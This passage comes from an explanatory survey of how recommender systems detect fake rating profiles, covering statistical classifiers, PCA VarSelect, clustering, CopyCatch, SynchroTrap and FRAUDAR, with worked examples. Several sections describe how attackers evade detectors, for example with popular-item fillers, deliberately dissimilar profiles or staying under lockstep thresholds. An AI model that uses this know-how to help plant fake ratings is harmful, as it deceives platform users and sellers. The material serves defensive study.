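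Williams reports recall and the share of genuine users left unflagged, but not precision. When the data contained no attack, the classifier flagged about 3% of genuine users. If that rate held during an attack of size 1%, there would be 30 false alarms for every 10 fakes, and precision could not exceed 25% even if the classifier caught every fake. Each additional pattern a classifier has to recognise gives genuine users another way to resemble a fake. The two-feature tree had to recognise only one very distinctive pattern, which is probably why it raised far fewer false alarms.

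False alarms did little damage in this design. The recommender ignored flagged users' ratings when it made predictions for others, and its average error rose only from 0.7742 to 0.7772 stars, which was not statistically significant. But an average over all users can hide a loss for a minority. Williams points out that one strength of collaborative filtering is finding good suggestions for people with unusual tastes by matching them with similar users. A detector is also most likely to flag these people. A site that suspended flagged accounts instead of ignoring their ratings would harm them more directly.

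Without detection, average attacks of size 5% raised the target's predicted rating by about 1.4 stars or more. Chirita and colleagues' detector cut the effect of small average attacks by at least half, and the new classifier cut it further. The exceptions were very large attacks, which changed the whole dataset's statistics enough to look normal, and very small segment attacks, which the older detector handled better.

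For profiles covering 3% of the catalogue, the classifier's recall on random, average and bandwagon attacks declined slowly as the attacks grew. Its recall on segment attacks, by contrast, was very poor at an attack size of 0.5% and improved as the number of nearly identical profiles grew. The classifier also had great difficulty detecting small "love/hate" attacks, which give the target the lowest rating and random fillers the highest. These attacks require no knowledge of the site, yet they were the most effective way to nuke an item in user-based prediction.

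A high accuracy figure can be misleading when few of the profiles are fake. Williams trained a decision tree to identify the type of attack, and it classified 97.38% of profiles correctly in cross-validation, in which each part of the training data takes a turn as the test set. But only 10.5% of that data was fake, so a program that labeled every profile genuine would have scored 89.5%.

### Short profiles and unfamiliar attacks

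Williams ran many of the tests with fake profiles that rated 3% of the catalogue, about 50 films, because profiles of that length were the hardest to detect. The average pattern also worked best against user-based prediction at that length, so an attacker had less reason to use profiles that were easier to catch.

The DePaul group defended their focus on known patterns by arguing that these patterns work well because researchers derived them from the recommendation algorithms. An attacker who departs from them to avoid detection should therefore have less effect per profile and need more profiles, and a large attack is easier to notice by other means. A detector could then be useful without recognising every fake, because it would force attackers to use less efficient methods.

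Williams tested this argument with slightly disguised versions of the random and average patterns and found that it did not hold well. Recall on short average-pattern profiles fell by over 37% for push attacks and over 30% for nuke attacks, and recall on random nuke attacks fell by over 50%. Against a recommender with no detector, the disguised profiles were nearly as effective as the originals, so the disguise made attacks harder to detect without weakening them much. Longer profiles were still easier to recognise, even when disguised.

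Short profiles, which the classifier could not catch, lost much of their influence when Williams gave less weight to neighbours who had fewer than 50 rated items in common with the user. The classifier could recognise long profiles, so with both defences in place, none of the tested attacks shifted predictions by more than 0.06 stars, compared with 0.86 for the basic recommender. Williams cautions that the combination may work less well against attacks built on popular items, because their profiles have more rated items in common with each user.

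Training examples are also hard to get outside the laboratory. Sundar and colleagues note that recommender datasets contain very few reliable labels, and that researchers increasingly use methods that don't need them. A classifier trained on simulated fakes learns the researcher's idea of an attack, and its recall is then tested on more fakes of the same kind. Measuring its recall on real attacks would require knowing which accounts were fake.

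### Flags when fakes are rare

Even when a detector catches most fake raters, nearly all the accounts it flags may be genuine. Suppose a site has 1,000 genuine users and 5 fake ones, and its detector has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. It flags 4 of the fakes and 45 genuine users, so only 4 of the 49 flagged accounts, about 8%, are fake.

The general formula is

precision = recall × s ÷ (recall × s + false-alarm rate)

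where s is the attack size, the number of fakes divided by the number of genuine users. Better recall hardly helps here. If the detector caught all 5 fakes, precision would rise only to 10%. Reducing false alarms helps much more: at the original recall, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would give 4 false flags and a precision of 50%. The two-feature tree, which wrongly flagged only 0.07% of genuine users, would have a precision of about 87% on this site, provided that the attack was a segment attack and the tree still caught every fake. With so few fakes, however, it might not, given how poorly the broader classifier did on small segment attacks.

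On a large service, such a list could contain millions of real people, too many to check by hand, and suspending them all would be indefensible. A site could still use the flags for a milder response, such as giving those accounts' ratings less weight, or to choose which accounts to put through a test that takes more work.

### Copied profiles

All the features described so far depend on fake profiles having different statistics from genuine ones, a limit that better training data and lower false-alarm rates would not remove. If an attacker copies a real user's ratings and adds one for the target, the two profiles differ only in that rating. Suppose the copied profile has 150 ratings and the target has 200 ratings with an average of 2 stars. A 5-star rating of the target adds 3 ÷ 200 = 0.015 to the sum in the RDMA formula, or about 0.0001 after dividing by the fake profile's 151 ratings.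 Ordinary differences between users could easily hide a change that small. If the target had only 4 ratings, the same rating would add about 0.005 after the division, which might still be noticeable.

*Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) proves a general version of this point. A detector calculates its score from certain features of a profile. If those features have the same distribution among fakes as among genuine users, so does the score, and a randomly chosen fake outranks a randomly chosen genuine user exactly half the time. This holds for any method of calculating the score, so a more sophisticated classifier cannot help. Copied profiles meet the condition only approximately, because they all contain the target.

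Swarup and colleagues measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine user. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A classifier using RDMA, WDMA and profile length scored 0.982 against classic attacks on MovieLens data but only 0.584 against copied profiles. On CiaoDVD, a smaller dataset of DVD ratings, it fell from 0.840 to 0.617. The classifier's training data included labelled examples of copied profiles, so its scores fell because the features did not contain enough information to tell copies from originals.

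Features learned by a neural network had the same weakness. Swarup and colleagues also built detectors on LightGCN, a recommender that learns a list of numbers for each user from which items the user rated, ignoring the number of stars. On MovieLens, these detectors scored at least 0.936 against artificially generated profiles but between 0.48 and 0.51 against copies. Scores fell less on Amazon reviews of musical instruments, from 0.99 to about 0.81, and on CiaoDVD, from 0.88 to 0.85. Neither catalogue size nor the number of ratings per user explained the differences, so an operator cannot assume that a result from one dataset will hold on another.

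The copies were still easy to find by other means. Swarup and colleagues found each profile's closest match, measuring similarity as the number of items both profiles had rated divided by the number at least one had rated. This check needs no training, and it scored 0.92 to 0.97 in all four tests with copied profiles. But a copy and its original are each other's closest match, so the check flags the genuine user who was copied along with the fake. In one MovieLens test with 91 fakes, 90 genuine users closely matched one of them. The check also did worse than guessing against ordinary mixtures of random, average and bandwagon profiles, scoring 0.34 to 0.39, because those fakes had less in common with their closest match than genuine users did with theirs.

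## Finding groups of fake profiles by their correlation

An attacker who needs fifty fake profiles will usually have software generate them all by the same method. These profiles share properties that real people's profiles lack, even when each looks normal on its own. Group detectors compare profiles with one another to find these properties. Many of these detectors are unsupervised, so they need no labelled examples of fakes. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, argued for unsupervised detection because existing detectors had low precision and needed a lot of training data.

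### Principal components of a crowd

Mehta's best-known method, which he developed further with Wolfgang Nejdl, is PCA VarSelect. PCA stands for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a large table. The method has four steps:

1. Take the ratings matrix, with one row per user, and standardise each row by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
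2. Calculate the covariance between every pair of users. This is the average, over all items, of the product of their standardised values. It is high when two users' rows rise and fall on the same items.
3. Find the principal components of the resulting table. The first is a list of weights, one per user, whose squares add up to 1. Of all such lists, it is the one for which the weighted sum of the users' rows varies most from item to item. Each later component does the same for the variation that the earlier ones leave over.
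4. Square each user's weights in the first three to five components and add them up. Flag the users with the lowest totals.

Statisticians use the same procedure to discard variables that add little to a dataset. VarSelect, short for "variable selection", treats each user as a variable.

The method flags the users who contribute least to the leading components, even though the usual argument for it is that fake profiles are highly correlated with each other. Hurley, Cheng and Zhang (2009), in *Statistical attack detection*, explained its success by how people and attackers choose what to rate. Real people mostly rate popular items, so their rows overlap heavily and the leading components largely reflect this shared habit. Classic attacks use filler items picked at random from the whole catalogue. In the MovieLens dataset with 1,682 films, two fake profiles that each rate 84 random films (5%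 of the catalogue) share only about four fillers. They may agree closely on those four, but over the whole catalogue they have little covariance with each other or with anyone else.

### Three people and two fakes

Suppose a site has 40 films. Films A to D are popular, T is the target, and nobody has rated the 29 films left out of this table:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
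| Omar | 5 | 4 | 4 | | 3 | | | | | | |
| Pia | 4 | 5 | | 3 | | 4 | | | | | |
| Ravi | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | | | | | | | |
| Fake 1 | | 4 | | | | | 4 | 3 | | | 5 |
| Fake 2 | | | 4 | | | | | | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Count every empty cell as zero. Each row then adds up to 16, so its mean over 40 films is 0.4, and its squared deviations from that mean add up to 59.6. For Omar and Ravi, the products of their ratings are 25 for A, 16 for B and 12 for C, or 53 in total. Subtracting 40 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 and dividing by 59.6 gives a covariance of 0.78. The other pairs work the same way:

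| | Omar | Pia | Ravi | Fake 1 | Fake 2 | Squared weight in first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 1 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Pia | 0.56 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Ravi | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Fake 1 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Fake 2 | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.01 |

The two fakes have by far the lowest weights, so a detector set to flag two accounts would flag both. Nothing about either profile is strange by itself. Each has the same number of ratings and the same average as the real ones. (The example stops at the first component because, with so few films, the shared target would give the fakes a lot of weight in the second. In a catalogue of 1,682 films, one shared rating matters much less.)

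### The number of attackers

On MovieLens data, PCA VarSelect performed very well against average attacks of size 10% over a range of filler sizes, and about as well against random and bandwagon attacks. It also worked against a mixture of all three, which is hard to detect with a method designed around one pattern.

The method ranks users but does not set a cutoff between fake and genuine ones, so someone has to choose how many accounts to flag. These results depend on setting that number to the true number of fakes, which no operator knows. Precision and recall are then always equal, because for every fake the detector misses, it flags one genuine user instead.

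If an operator misjudges the size of an attack, the detector will flag genuine users or miss fake ones. Suppose an operator with 943 genuine users expects an attack of size 10% and flags 94 accounts. If there are only 9 fakes, then even a detector that ranks them perfectly will flag 85 genuine accounts, so its precision is under 10%. If there is no attack, all 94 flagged accounts are genuine. If the operator instead expects 9 fakes and there are 94, recall cannot exceed 10%. Later researchers tried to avoid having to estimate the attack size by running the analysis twice, before and after adding random noise.

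Bryan, O'Mahony and Cunningham (2008), in *Unsupervised Retrieval of Attack Profiles in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, got around the problem differently. Their algorithm, UnRAP, borrows a score that biologists use to find groups of genes that are active together:

H(u) = Σ [r(u,i) − a(i) − m(u) + μ]² ÷ Σ [r(u,i) − m(u)]²

As before, a(i) is the item's average, m(u) is the user's average and μ is the overall average. The score is zero if the user's likes and dislikes follow the items' averages exactly, and it rises as the averages explain less of them.

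UnRAP sorts users by this score and examines the ten highest. The item on which their ratings deviate most from their own averages becomes the suspected target. The algorithm then moves a window of ten users down the list, one user at a time, and adds up the deviations on that item within the window. It stops when the sum reaches zero, which suggests that the window has moved past the attackers. It flags all the users it has passed except those who did not rate the target or who rated it in the opposite direction. The data therefore determine how many accounts it flags. Bryan and colleagues report that it did particularly well against medium-sized attacks, where other methods were weaker.

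### Sorting profiles into clusters

A more direct way to look for groups is to cluster similar profiles and then decide which cluster is the attack. Mehta's second method did this with probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA), a model in which each user's ratings come from a mixture of a few hidden types of taste. Users who mostly share a type form a cluster. Strong attacks tended to end up in a single cluster, and the method flagged the cluster whose profiles were closest together on average. It picked the wrong cluster about 20% of the time, so its recall against average attacks of size 10% never rose above 80%. When a PLSA detector picks the wrong cluster, it can miss the whole attack and flag a group of real people with similar tastes instead. Weaker attacks were harder still to detect, because their profiles spread over several clusters.

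O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre had earlier applied clustering only at the moment of prediction. When the recommender predicts Ann's rating of a film, their method splits her neighbours into two clusters and compares their average ratings of that film. If the averages are far apart, it treats this as an attack and removes the cluster whose ratings vary less, since fake profiles all give the film similar ratings. This targets only the profiles attacking that film.

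In a test with a nuke attack on MovieLens, at most a quarter of the neighbours the filter kept were fake, whatever the attack size. When the attack was small, a significant part of the cluster the filter removed was genuine. On a system with no attack, the filter raised the average prediction error by around 10%, while Williams's supervised classifier raised it by less than half a percent. Even without an attack, neighbours can split into two groups over a film that divides opinion.

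In *Shilling Attack Detection*, Lee and Zhu (2012) grouped profiles by their filler ratings, which make up most of a typical fake profile. They first picked out distinct kinds of behaviour using multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of differences between profiles into a map where similar profiles lie close together. They then used clustering to separate the attackers from the other users.

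### Average over popular

If PCA VarSelect works because attackers choose fillers at random, an attacker can defeat it by choosing them the way real users do. Hurley and colleagues showed this with an attack they called "average over popular", which follows the average pattern but draws its fillers only from the most popular items. According to Sundar and colleagues, every item in the top X% is equally likely to be chosen, and X affects how easy the profiles are to detect.

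In the 40-film example, suppose Fake 1 rates films A, B and C, and Fake 2 rates A, B and D, each at its average rounded to a whole star. Both still give T five stars. The squared weights in the first component become:

| | Random fillers | Popular fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Pia | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Ravi | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Fake 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Fake 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

A detector set to flag the two lowest would now flag Omar and Pia, two of the three real people, and miss both fakes. The fakes are more typical of the crowd than Omar and Pia, who have each rated a film that nobody else has.

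It is less clear how much this disguise weakens the attack. Sundar and colleagues consider popular fillers much more effective than random ones, which is plausible for user-based prediction, where bandwagon profiles benefit from popular items in the same way. But in one MovieLens experiment, average-pattern profiles built from the 100 most-rated films put the target into only 3% of users' top-ten lists at an attack size of 2%. Other profiles of the same length, also built from popular films but with ratings fitted to the recommender's formula, reached 65%. So an attack that uses popular fillers can be either weak or strong.

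### Likelihood ratios

Hurley and colleagues also built a detector that could find many of these disguised profiles. They made one statistical model of genuine profiles and another of attack profiles, then compared how probable a given profile was under each. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test based on this ratio has the highest possible recall for any chosen false-alarm rate, but only if both models are correct.

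A simplified version that considers only which films a user has rated shows how much the attack model matters. Suppose a catalogue has 100 popular films, each of which a genuine user has rated with probability 30%, and 900 others, each with probability 2%. On average, a genuine user has rated 30 popular films and 18 others, 48 in all. An attacker who picks 48 filler films at random from the whole catalogue rates each film with probability 4.8%. An attacker who picks all 48 from the popular films rates each of those with probability 48% and never rates the others.

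For each film, the detector divides the probability of what the user did (rating it or not) under the attack model by the probability under the genuine model, and takes the logarithm. Adding these up over all 1,000 films gives the profile's score. A positive score points to a fake:

| Profile | Popular films rated | Other films rated | Score if the detector's model is random fillers | Score if its model is popular fillers |
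|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical genuine user | 30 | 18 | −43 | Ruled out as a fake |
| Fake with random fillers | 5 | 43 | +33 | Ruled out as a fake |
| Fake with popular fillers | 48 | 0 | −98 | +25 |

A score of +33 means the profile is over 100 trillion times as probable under the attack model as under the genuine one. This overstates the certainty, because the calculation wrongly treats a person's film choices as independent. Still, it shows why random fillers are so easy to detect. Hurley and colleagues' statistical approach was also highly successful against the random, average and bandwagon patterns.

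The bottom row is more troubling, because the detector with the old attack model scores a fake with popular fillers as more clearly genuine than a typical real user. With a model that matches the attack, it catches the fake easily, because hardly anyone who has rated 48 popular films has rated nothing else. But it then misses fakes with random fillers, so an operator would need both models, and a third when attackers change their method again.

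Hurley and colleagues detected the average-over-popular attack with a supervised version of their approach, which learned from labelled profiles, and an unsupervised version, which needed no labels. The unsupervised version separated attackers from genuine users by fitting a mixture of Gaussians, which models the data as several overlapping bell-shaped groups. This relies on the assumption that attackers and genuine users behave differently in whatever the model measures. Zhang and Kulkarni later proposed another unsupervised method, which searches a network of similarities between profiles for an unusually dense group. On the small MovieLens dataset it did better than UnRAP, and it also performed well against average-over-popular attacks.

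### When the recipe changes

The same thing happened to detectors that rely on fakes resembling each other. Cheng and Hurley (2009), in *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, designed fake profiles with low similarity to one another, which could easily avoid PCA-based detection and remained effective. The profiles targeted recommenders that group users into clusters, which had seemed robust. With fakes equal to 5% of the real users, an ordinary average attack increased the number of predictions of four stars or more by about 10%, and the diverse version increased it by 40%. Cheng and Hurley argued that these recommenders had looked safe only because nobody had designed an attack for them. O'Mahony and his colleagues similarly found that an attacker who knew how their neighbourhood filter decided whether an attack was under way could avoid it, though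 the attack became somewhat less effective.

Each of these detectors relied on a property of the fake profiles that the attacker could change. PCA VarSelect relied on random fillers, and PLSA clustering relied on close resemblance between the fakes. The detectors did achieve high precision and recall in experiments, but those results describe attackers who do not react to the detector. Recall will probably fall once attackers learn how the detector works, and the operator may not notice, because the missed fakes will look like ordinary users.

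Researchers are still developing detectors for better-disguised attacks. *Is there a bottom line for poisoning?* (2026) describes a detector for highly concealed attacks. On average, it improved the detection rate by 12.34% over existing methods and reduced the false-alarm rate by 2.75%. In a search of real, unlabelled data, the suspicious accounts had extreme ratings and contradictory review styles. Attackers can change both habits, but it is harder for them to avoid rating the target, and a large attack needs many accounts to rate it. This is why UnRAP's last step checks which accounts rated the target and in which direction.

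## Shared targets and timing on live platforms

A seller of fake ratings has to meet deadlines with a limited supply of accounts, so the same accounts often post ratings for many customers. Some detectors therefore search for lockstep behaviour, in which many accounts act on the same items at nearly the same times, and rely little on what each profile looks like.

Much of this work comes from social networks, where users "Like" pages or follow accounts instead of giving stars. The data still form a table of users and items, but each filled cell contains the time of the Like or follow, not a rating. Facebook ran two of these detectors on its live site, so they faced real attackers, but nobody had a list of the fake accounts to check the results against.

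### Groups that Like the same pages

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a detector that Facebook used to find Likes obtained by deceit. A page with many Likes looks popular and reaches more people, so some attackers inflate the count. Because each user can Like a page only once, an attacker needs many accounts. Facebook's other defences made accounts hard to get, so attackers reused the ones they had.

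CopyCatch looks for at least n accounts that all Liked the same m pages, where the Likes of each page fall within a short time window. Suppose n and m are both 3 and the window is two days. This table shows the day on which each account Liked each page:

| | Page A | Page B | Page C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account 1 | 3 | 17 | 40 |
| Account 2 | 3 | 18 | 40 |
| Account 3 | 4 | 17 | 41 |
| Account 4 | 3 | 29 | 75 |

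The first three accounts form a suspicious group. The fourth matches the group only on page A, and might belong to someone who likes the same pages but found the others at different times. Each page has its own time window, so the three accounts cannot avoid detection by waiting a few weeks between pages. CopyCatch can also flag accounts that match a group on most of the pages but not all.

Checking every combination of accounts and pages is impractical on a network of Facebook's size. CopyCatch instead starts from many random points and improves each one:

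1. Pick a Like at random and take its page and time as the starting point.
2. Find the accounts that Liked the chosen page or pages at around the chosen times.
3. Choose the m pages that most of these accounts Liked at around the same times, and centre each page's window on the average time of those Likes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few rounds, then flag the remaining accounts if there are at least n of them.

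One round of searching can miss attacks, so Beutel and colleagues ran the search 20 times on 3.3 billion Likes, with 1,000 starting points each time. After the eleventh run, only 13% of the accounts caught in an average run were new, which suggests that the search had found most of the groups that fit the definition. In a separate test with simulated attacks, a single run produced no false alarms. It found nearly all the accounts in larger attacks but few of the attacks that only just met the thresholds.

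The definition limits what an attacker can do undetected. Beutel and colleagues give the example of 20 accounts, 5 pages and a one-week window, which are not Facebook's real settings. An attacker with 1,000 accounts and 100 pages to promote could use every account on four of the pages, because a suspicious group needs five pages in common. On each of the other 96 pages, the attacker could use only 19 accounts. That gives 4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 Likes, compared with 100,000 without a detector. After that, the attacker could add fewer than three Likes a day to each of the 96 pages.

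This calculation assumes that the attacker fills one page after another. Dividing the accounts among pages differently might yield more Likes. Finding the maximum is a version of the Zarankiewicz problem, which was posed in 1951 and was still unsolved in general when Beutel and colleagues wrote their paper. The known upper bounds were not useful because, for realistic numbers, they exceeded the number of Likes the attacker could place with no detector at all.

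Small attacks can stay below the thresholds. Nineteen accounts hardly matter to a page with a million Likes, but they could easily outnumber the few people who rated an obscure film. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, promoted items with fake users equal to only 0.05% of the real ones, or 500 accounts on a site with a million users. The effect was modest. On Amazon book data, the target reached the top 20 for about 0.4% of the users tested. CopyCatch could also miss accounts that an attacker opens for a single customer if those accounts have only the target in common.

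### Matching actions in pairs

CopyCatch is designed for actions that a user can take only once per item. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) present SynchroTrap, which also covers repeated actions such as logging in or uploading photos. They had noticed that attackers' accounts often act together from a few IP addresses. In one case, 450 Facebook accounts promoted diet pills by uploading photos over a week while switching among a small set of addresses. Cao and colleagues attribute this pattern to the cost of machines and to customers' orders, which typically specify a number of followers to deliver within a set number of days.

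SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and an object. The object can be a target, such as a page, or a source, such as an IP address. Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for instance an hour. The similarity of two accounts over a longer period, such as a week, is

matched actions ÷ (first account's actions + second account's actions − matched actions)

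Suppose one account followed 10 people on Instagram, another followed 8, and 6 of these follows matched in both target and timing. Their similarity is 6 ÷ (10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5. If they had followed the same 6 people on different days, it would be 0. This is the same overlap measure used to expose copied profiles, except that the timing must also match.

The system links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treats each connected set as a cluster. Two dissimilar accounts can share a cluster if a chain of similar accounts connects them. This helps find groups whose members take turns, but it could also pull in a genuine user who resembles one member. As precautions, Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, and cancelled an account's action only if that action matched at least one action of every other account in the cluster.

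Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, far too many to compare every pair of accounts, so SynchroTrap compares only accounts that acted on the same object. It processes one day's data at a time and combines the daily results each week.

Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of accounts that can act on one object without detection, even for an attacker with unlimited accounts. If the period contains w matching windows, the limit is the number of ways to choose half of them. A week of one-hour windows has w = 168, which gives a limit of about 2 × 10^49 accounts, so the proof offers no practical protection. They argue more convincingly on economic grounds that an attacker who spreads the same work over more time or more machines pays more and has less to offer customers with deadlines.

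### Results at Facebook

Beutel and colleagues report a close investigation of 22 randomly chosen clusters that CopyCatch caught in February 2013. All 22 resulted from deceit, but only five consisted of fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, two from stolen passwords, one from other malware and one from tricking users. So most of the clusters involved real people whose accounts someone else was using. Checking that each account belonged to a real person would not have stopped these attacks. Detectors that look for unnatural profiles would also have difficulty catching them, since much of a hijacked account's history is genuine.

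Finding no innocent clusters in a sample of 22 is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly have been as high as 13%.

SynchroTrap's results for August 2013 are more detailed:

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts flagged | Precision in samples | Share that other defences had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page Likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 76% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 89% |
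| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | No comparison |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | No comparison |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 98% |

In one month, the system found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security team estimated its precision by inspecting random samples of the flagged accounts. The estimate for page Likes was 99.0%, which would mean that about 7,300 of the accounts flagged there were innocent. That is a lot of people, but only about 0.001% of Facebook's daily users, a far lower false-alarm rate than that of Williams's broad classifier.

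The strict settings behind this result also let attacks through, since Facebook ignored small clusters by design. The many new finds show that Facebook's older defences had missed a great deal. Nobody could measure recall, so how much SynchroTrap itself missed is unknown.

Many of these accounts were hijacked too. Of the accounts that Facebook classified for app installations, 42.9% were compromised by malware, 21.4% belonged to users who had been tricked, and 28.6% were fake. These percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the sample may have been small. Each campaign used relatively few IP addresses, but the two million accounts used about 1.2 million in total, so blocking a short list would not have stopped every campaign.

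Attackers seem to have reacted. The number of accounts that SynchroTrap caught for page Likes and Instagram follows fell after the first month, then settled at around 100,000 a week. Cao and colleagues suspect that attackers ran short of accounts or paused to protect them, but some may also have changed their methods to avoid detection. CopyCatch's catches also declined, for similarly unclear reasons.

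Facebook challenged accounts caught by SynchroTrap with tests such as a code sent by text message, but between 5% and 15% of the accounts were caught again. Either the attacker had passed the test, or the rightful owner had passed it and the attacker then used the account again. For accounts caught by CopyCatch, Facebook removed some of the past month's Likes and blocked new ones for a month. This limits the damage regardless of who controls the account, and does relatively little harm to an innocent user.

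### Dense blocks and camouflage

Matching times helps little against a patient attacker, or on a site that does not record when people act. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) uses only the record of who acted on which items. If 200 accounts all rate the same 20 products, they create a block in the table of accounts and products that is much fuller than its surroundings. Attackers can try to hide this block with camouflage, by also rating honest items, often popular ones. Hijacked accounts already have camouflage from their owners' real ratings.

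In its basic form, FRAUDAR scores any group of users and items by its density:

density = total weight of the ratings inside the group ÷ number of users and items in the group

The weight of a rating is 1 ÷ log(d + 5), where d is the number of ratings the item has from all users, so ratings of popular items count for less. To find a dense group, the algorithm starts with every user and item and repeatedly removes the one that contributes the least weight. When nothing is left, it returns the densest group from any step. Hooi and colleagues prove that this group is at least half as dense as the densest one in the data.

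Suppose 20 fake accounts all rate the same five obscure films, each of which has 25 ratings. On the same site, 200 genuine fans have each rated five of the same ten blockbusters, each of which has 10,000 ratings.

| Group | Ratings inside | Users and items | Density with equal weights | Density with FRAUDAR's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes and their targets | 100 | 25 | 4.0 | 1.18 |
| Fans and blockbusters | 1,000 | 210 | 4.8 | 0.52 |

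With equal weights, the fans look more suspicious than the fakes, but FRAUDAR's weights make the fakes' group more than twice as dense as the fans'.

Camouflage cannot lower the fakes' score. If each fake also rated 50 blockbusters, those ratings would fall outside the group of fakes and targets, and the 100 ratings inside the group would keep their weights, because a rating's weight depends on the item. If it depended on how many items the user had rated, fakes could lower their score by padding their profiles, as they can with RDMA.

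The proof also limits undetected attacks, which can be at most twice as dense as the group that FRAUDAR returns. This limit depends on the site's genuine users. Hooi and colleagues calculated it for several datasets, assuming that at least half of each target's reviews are fake. On TripAdvisor, 50 accounts attacking 100 products would have to post less than 2% of the 5,000 possible reviews to be sure of staying under the limit, which is an average of fewer than two per account.

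But the TripAdvisor dataset has about 82,000 users and 90,000 reviews, so the average user has written barely more than one, and any dense group stands out. Users in the small MovieLens dataset have each rated far more items, so genuine groups are much denser and an attacker could add far more fake ratings without standing out. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that FRAUDAR is unlikely to find an attack that is much less dense than the densest genuine group.

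They also tested FRAUDAR on simulated attacks, adding 200 fake users and 200 target products to a sample of 2,000 Amazon users and 2,000 products. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was above 0.95 with and without camouflage, as long as each fake user reviewed at least 4% of the targets. However, adding fake users equal to 10% of the real ones is a large attack, and Amazon reviews are sparse.

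The more convincing test used Twitter's network of followers from July 2009, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. FRAUDAR found a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, in which 68% of all possible links existed. Hooi and colleagues took a random sample of 125 accounts from each side, mixed them with unflagged accounts, and labelled them all without knowing which were which:

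| | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Flagged followers | 57% |
| Flagged accounts they followed | 40% |
| Unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers | 25% |
| Unflagged accounts chosen at random | 12% |

In addition, 41% of the flagged followers had posted tweets advertising one of two services that sell followers, which hardly any unflagged accounts had done. The labels came from profiles and tweets, while FRAUDAR had used only the links between accounts, so the two kinds of evidence were independent. FRAUDAR's precision is still uncertain, because the 43% of flagged followers without visible signs of fraud may include well-hidden fakes and genuine users, and some of the deleted accounts may not have been fraudulent.

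### Fake reviews on Yelp and Amazon

On review sites, a detector can also examine the text. In an earlier experiment, Myle Ott and colleagues paid people a dollar per review to write 400 fake hotel reviews. A program that used pairs of neighbouring words distinguished these from genuine reviews about 90% of the time.

Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tried the same method on reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants from Yelp, which filters out suspicious reviews but keeps them public. They used equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews, so guessing would be right half the time. The text classifiers were only about 68% accurate. A classifier based on reviewers' behaviour instead of their words reached 86%.

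Mukherjee and colleagues traced the difference between the two text results to word choice. The paid writers used noticeably different words from genuine guests, whereas Yelp's filtered reviews used much the same words as the unfiltered ones. Fakes commissioned for an experiment can therefore be much easier to detect than those on a real site.

The balanced samples also made the classifiers look better than they were. Yelp had filtered only about 14% of the reviews in the full dataset, and in that natural mixture the F1 score was about 0.32. If the behavioural classifier missed filtered reviews and wrongly flagged unfiltered ones at the same rate, only about half of the reviews it flagged in the full dataset would be ones that Yelp had filtered.

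A more basic problem is that these figures measure agreement with Yelp's filter rather than success at finding fakes. Yelp keeps its algorithm secret and accepts that it removes some genuine reviews. The filter presumably also misses some fakes, which then count as genuine in the data. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the filter itself relies on behaviour. If so, a behavioural classifier will tend to agree with the filter even when the filter is wrong. The poor result for text could mean that real fakes are written well enough to resemble genuine reviews, or that many of the filtered reviews are genuine.

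Human judgement does not solve this problem, because people are poor at recognising fake reviews. Observing the purchase of reviews helps more. In *Detecting Fake-Review Buyers Using Network Structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) observed which Amazon sellers bought reviews, so they did not have to rely on Amazon's filter. The buyers' products were closely connected through shared reviewers, and methods that used this network structure identified the buyers accurately, even without labelled examples. Sellers can change the wording of fake reviews more easily than they can change the pool of people who write them.

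This is the best evidence that shared targets expose fake raters on live platforms, although it covers only purchases that outsiders could observe. It also identifies products whose sellers bought reviews, and those products may have many honest reviewers too. Removing every review of such a product would punish those reviewers for something the seller did.

An operator could get better evidence about its detector by buying fake ratings for a test product and counting how many the detector catches. Yelp has already run a sting operation to expose businesses that buy reviews. Such a test would measure recall on fake ratings that sellers actually produce, though only for the sellers that the operator finds.

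### Detecting profiles written by language models

Language models can now write fluent reviews for a fake profile and keep its ratings consistent with an invented person's tastes. In *TH-GNN*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) built a detector for such profiles that combines text, timing and the network of users and items. They are the researchers who tested detectors on copied profiles.

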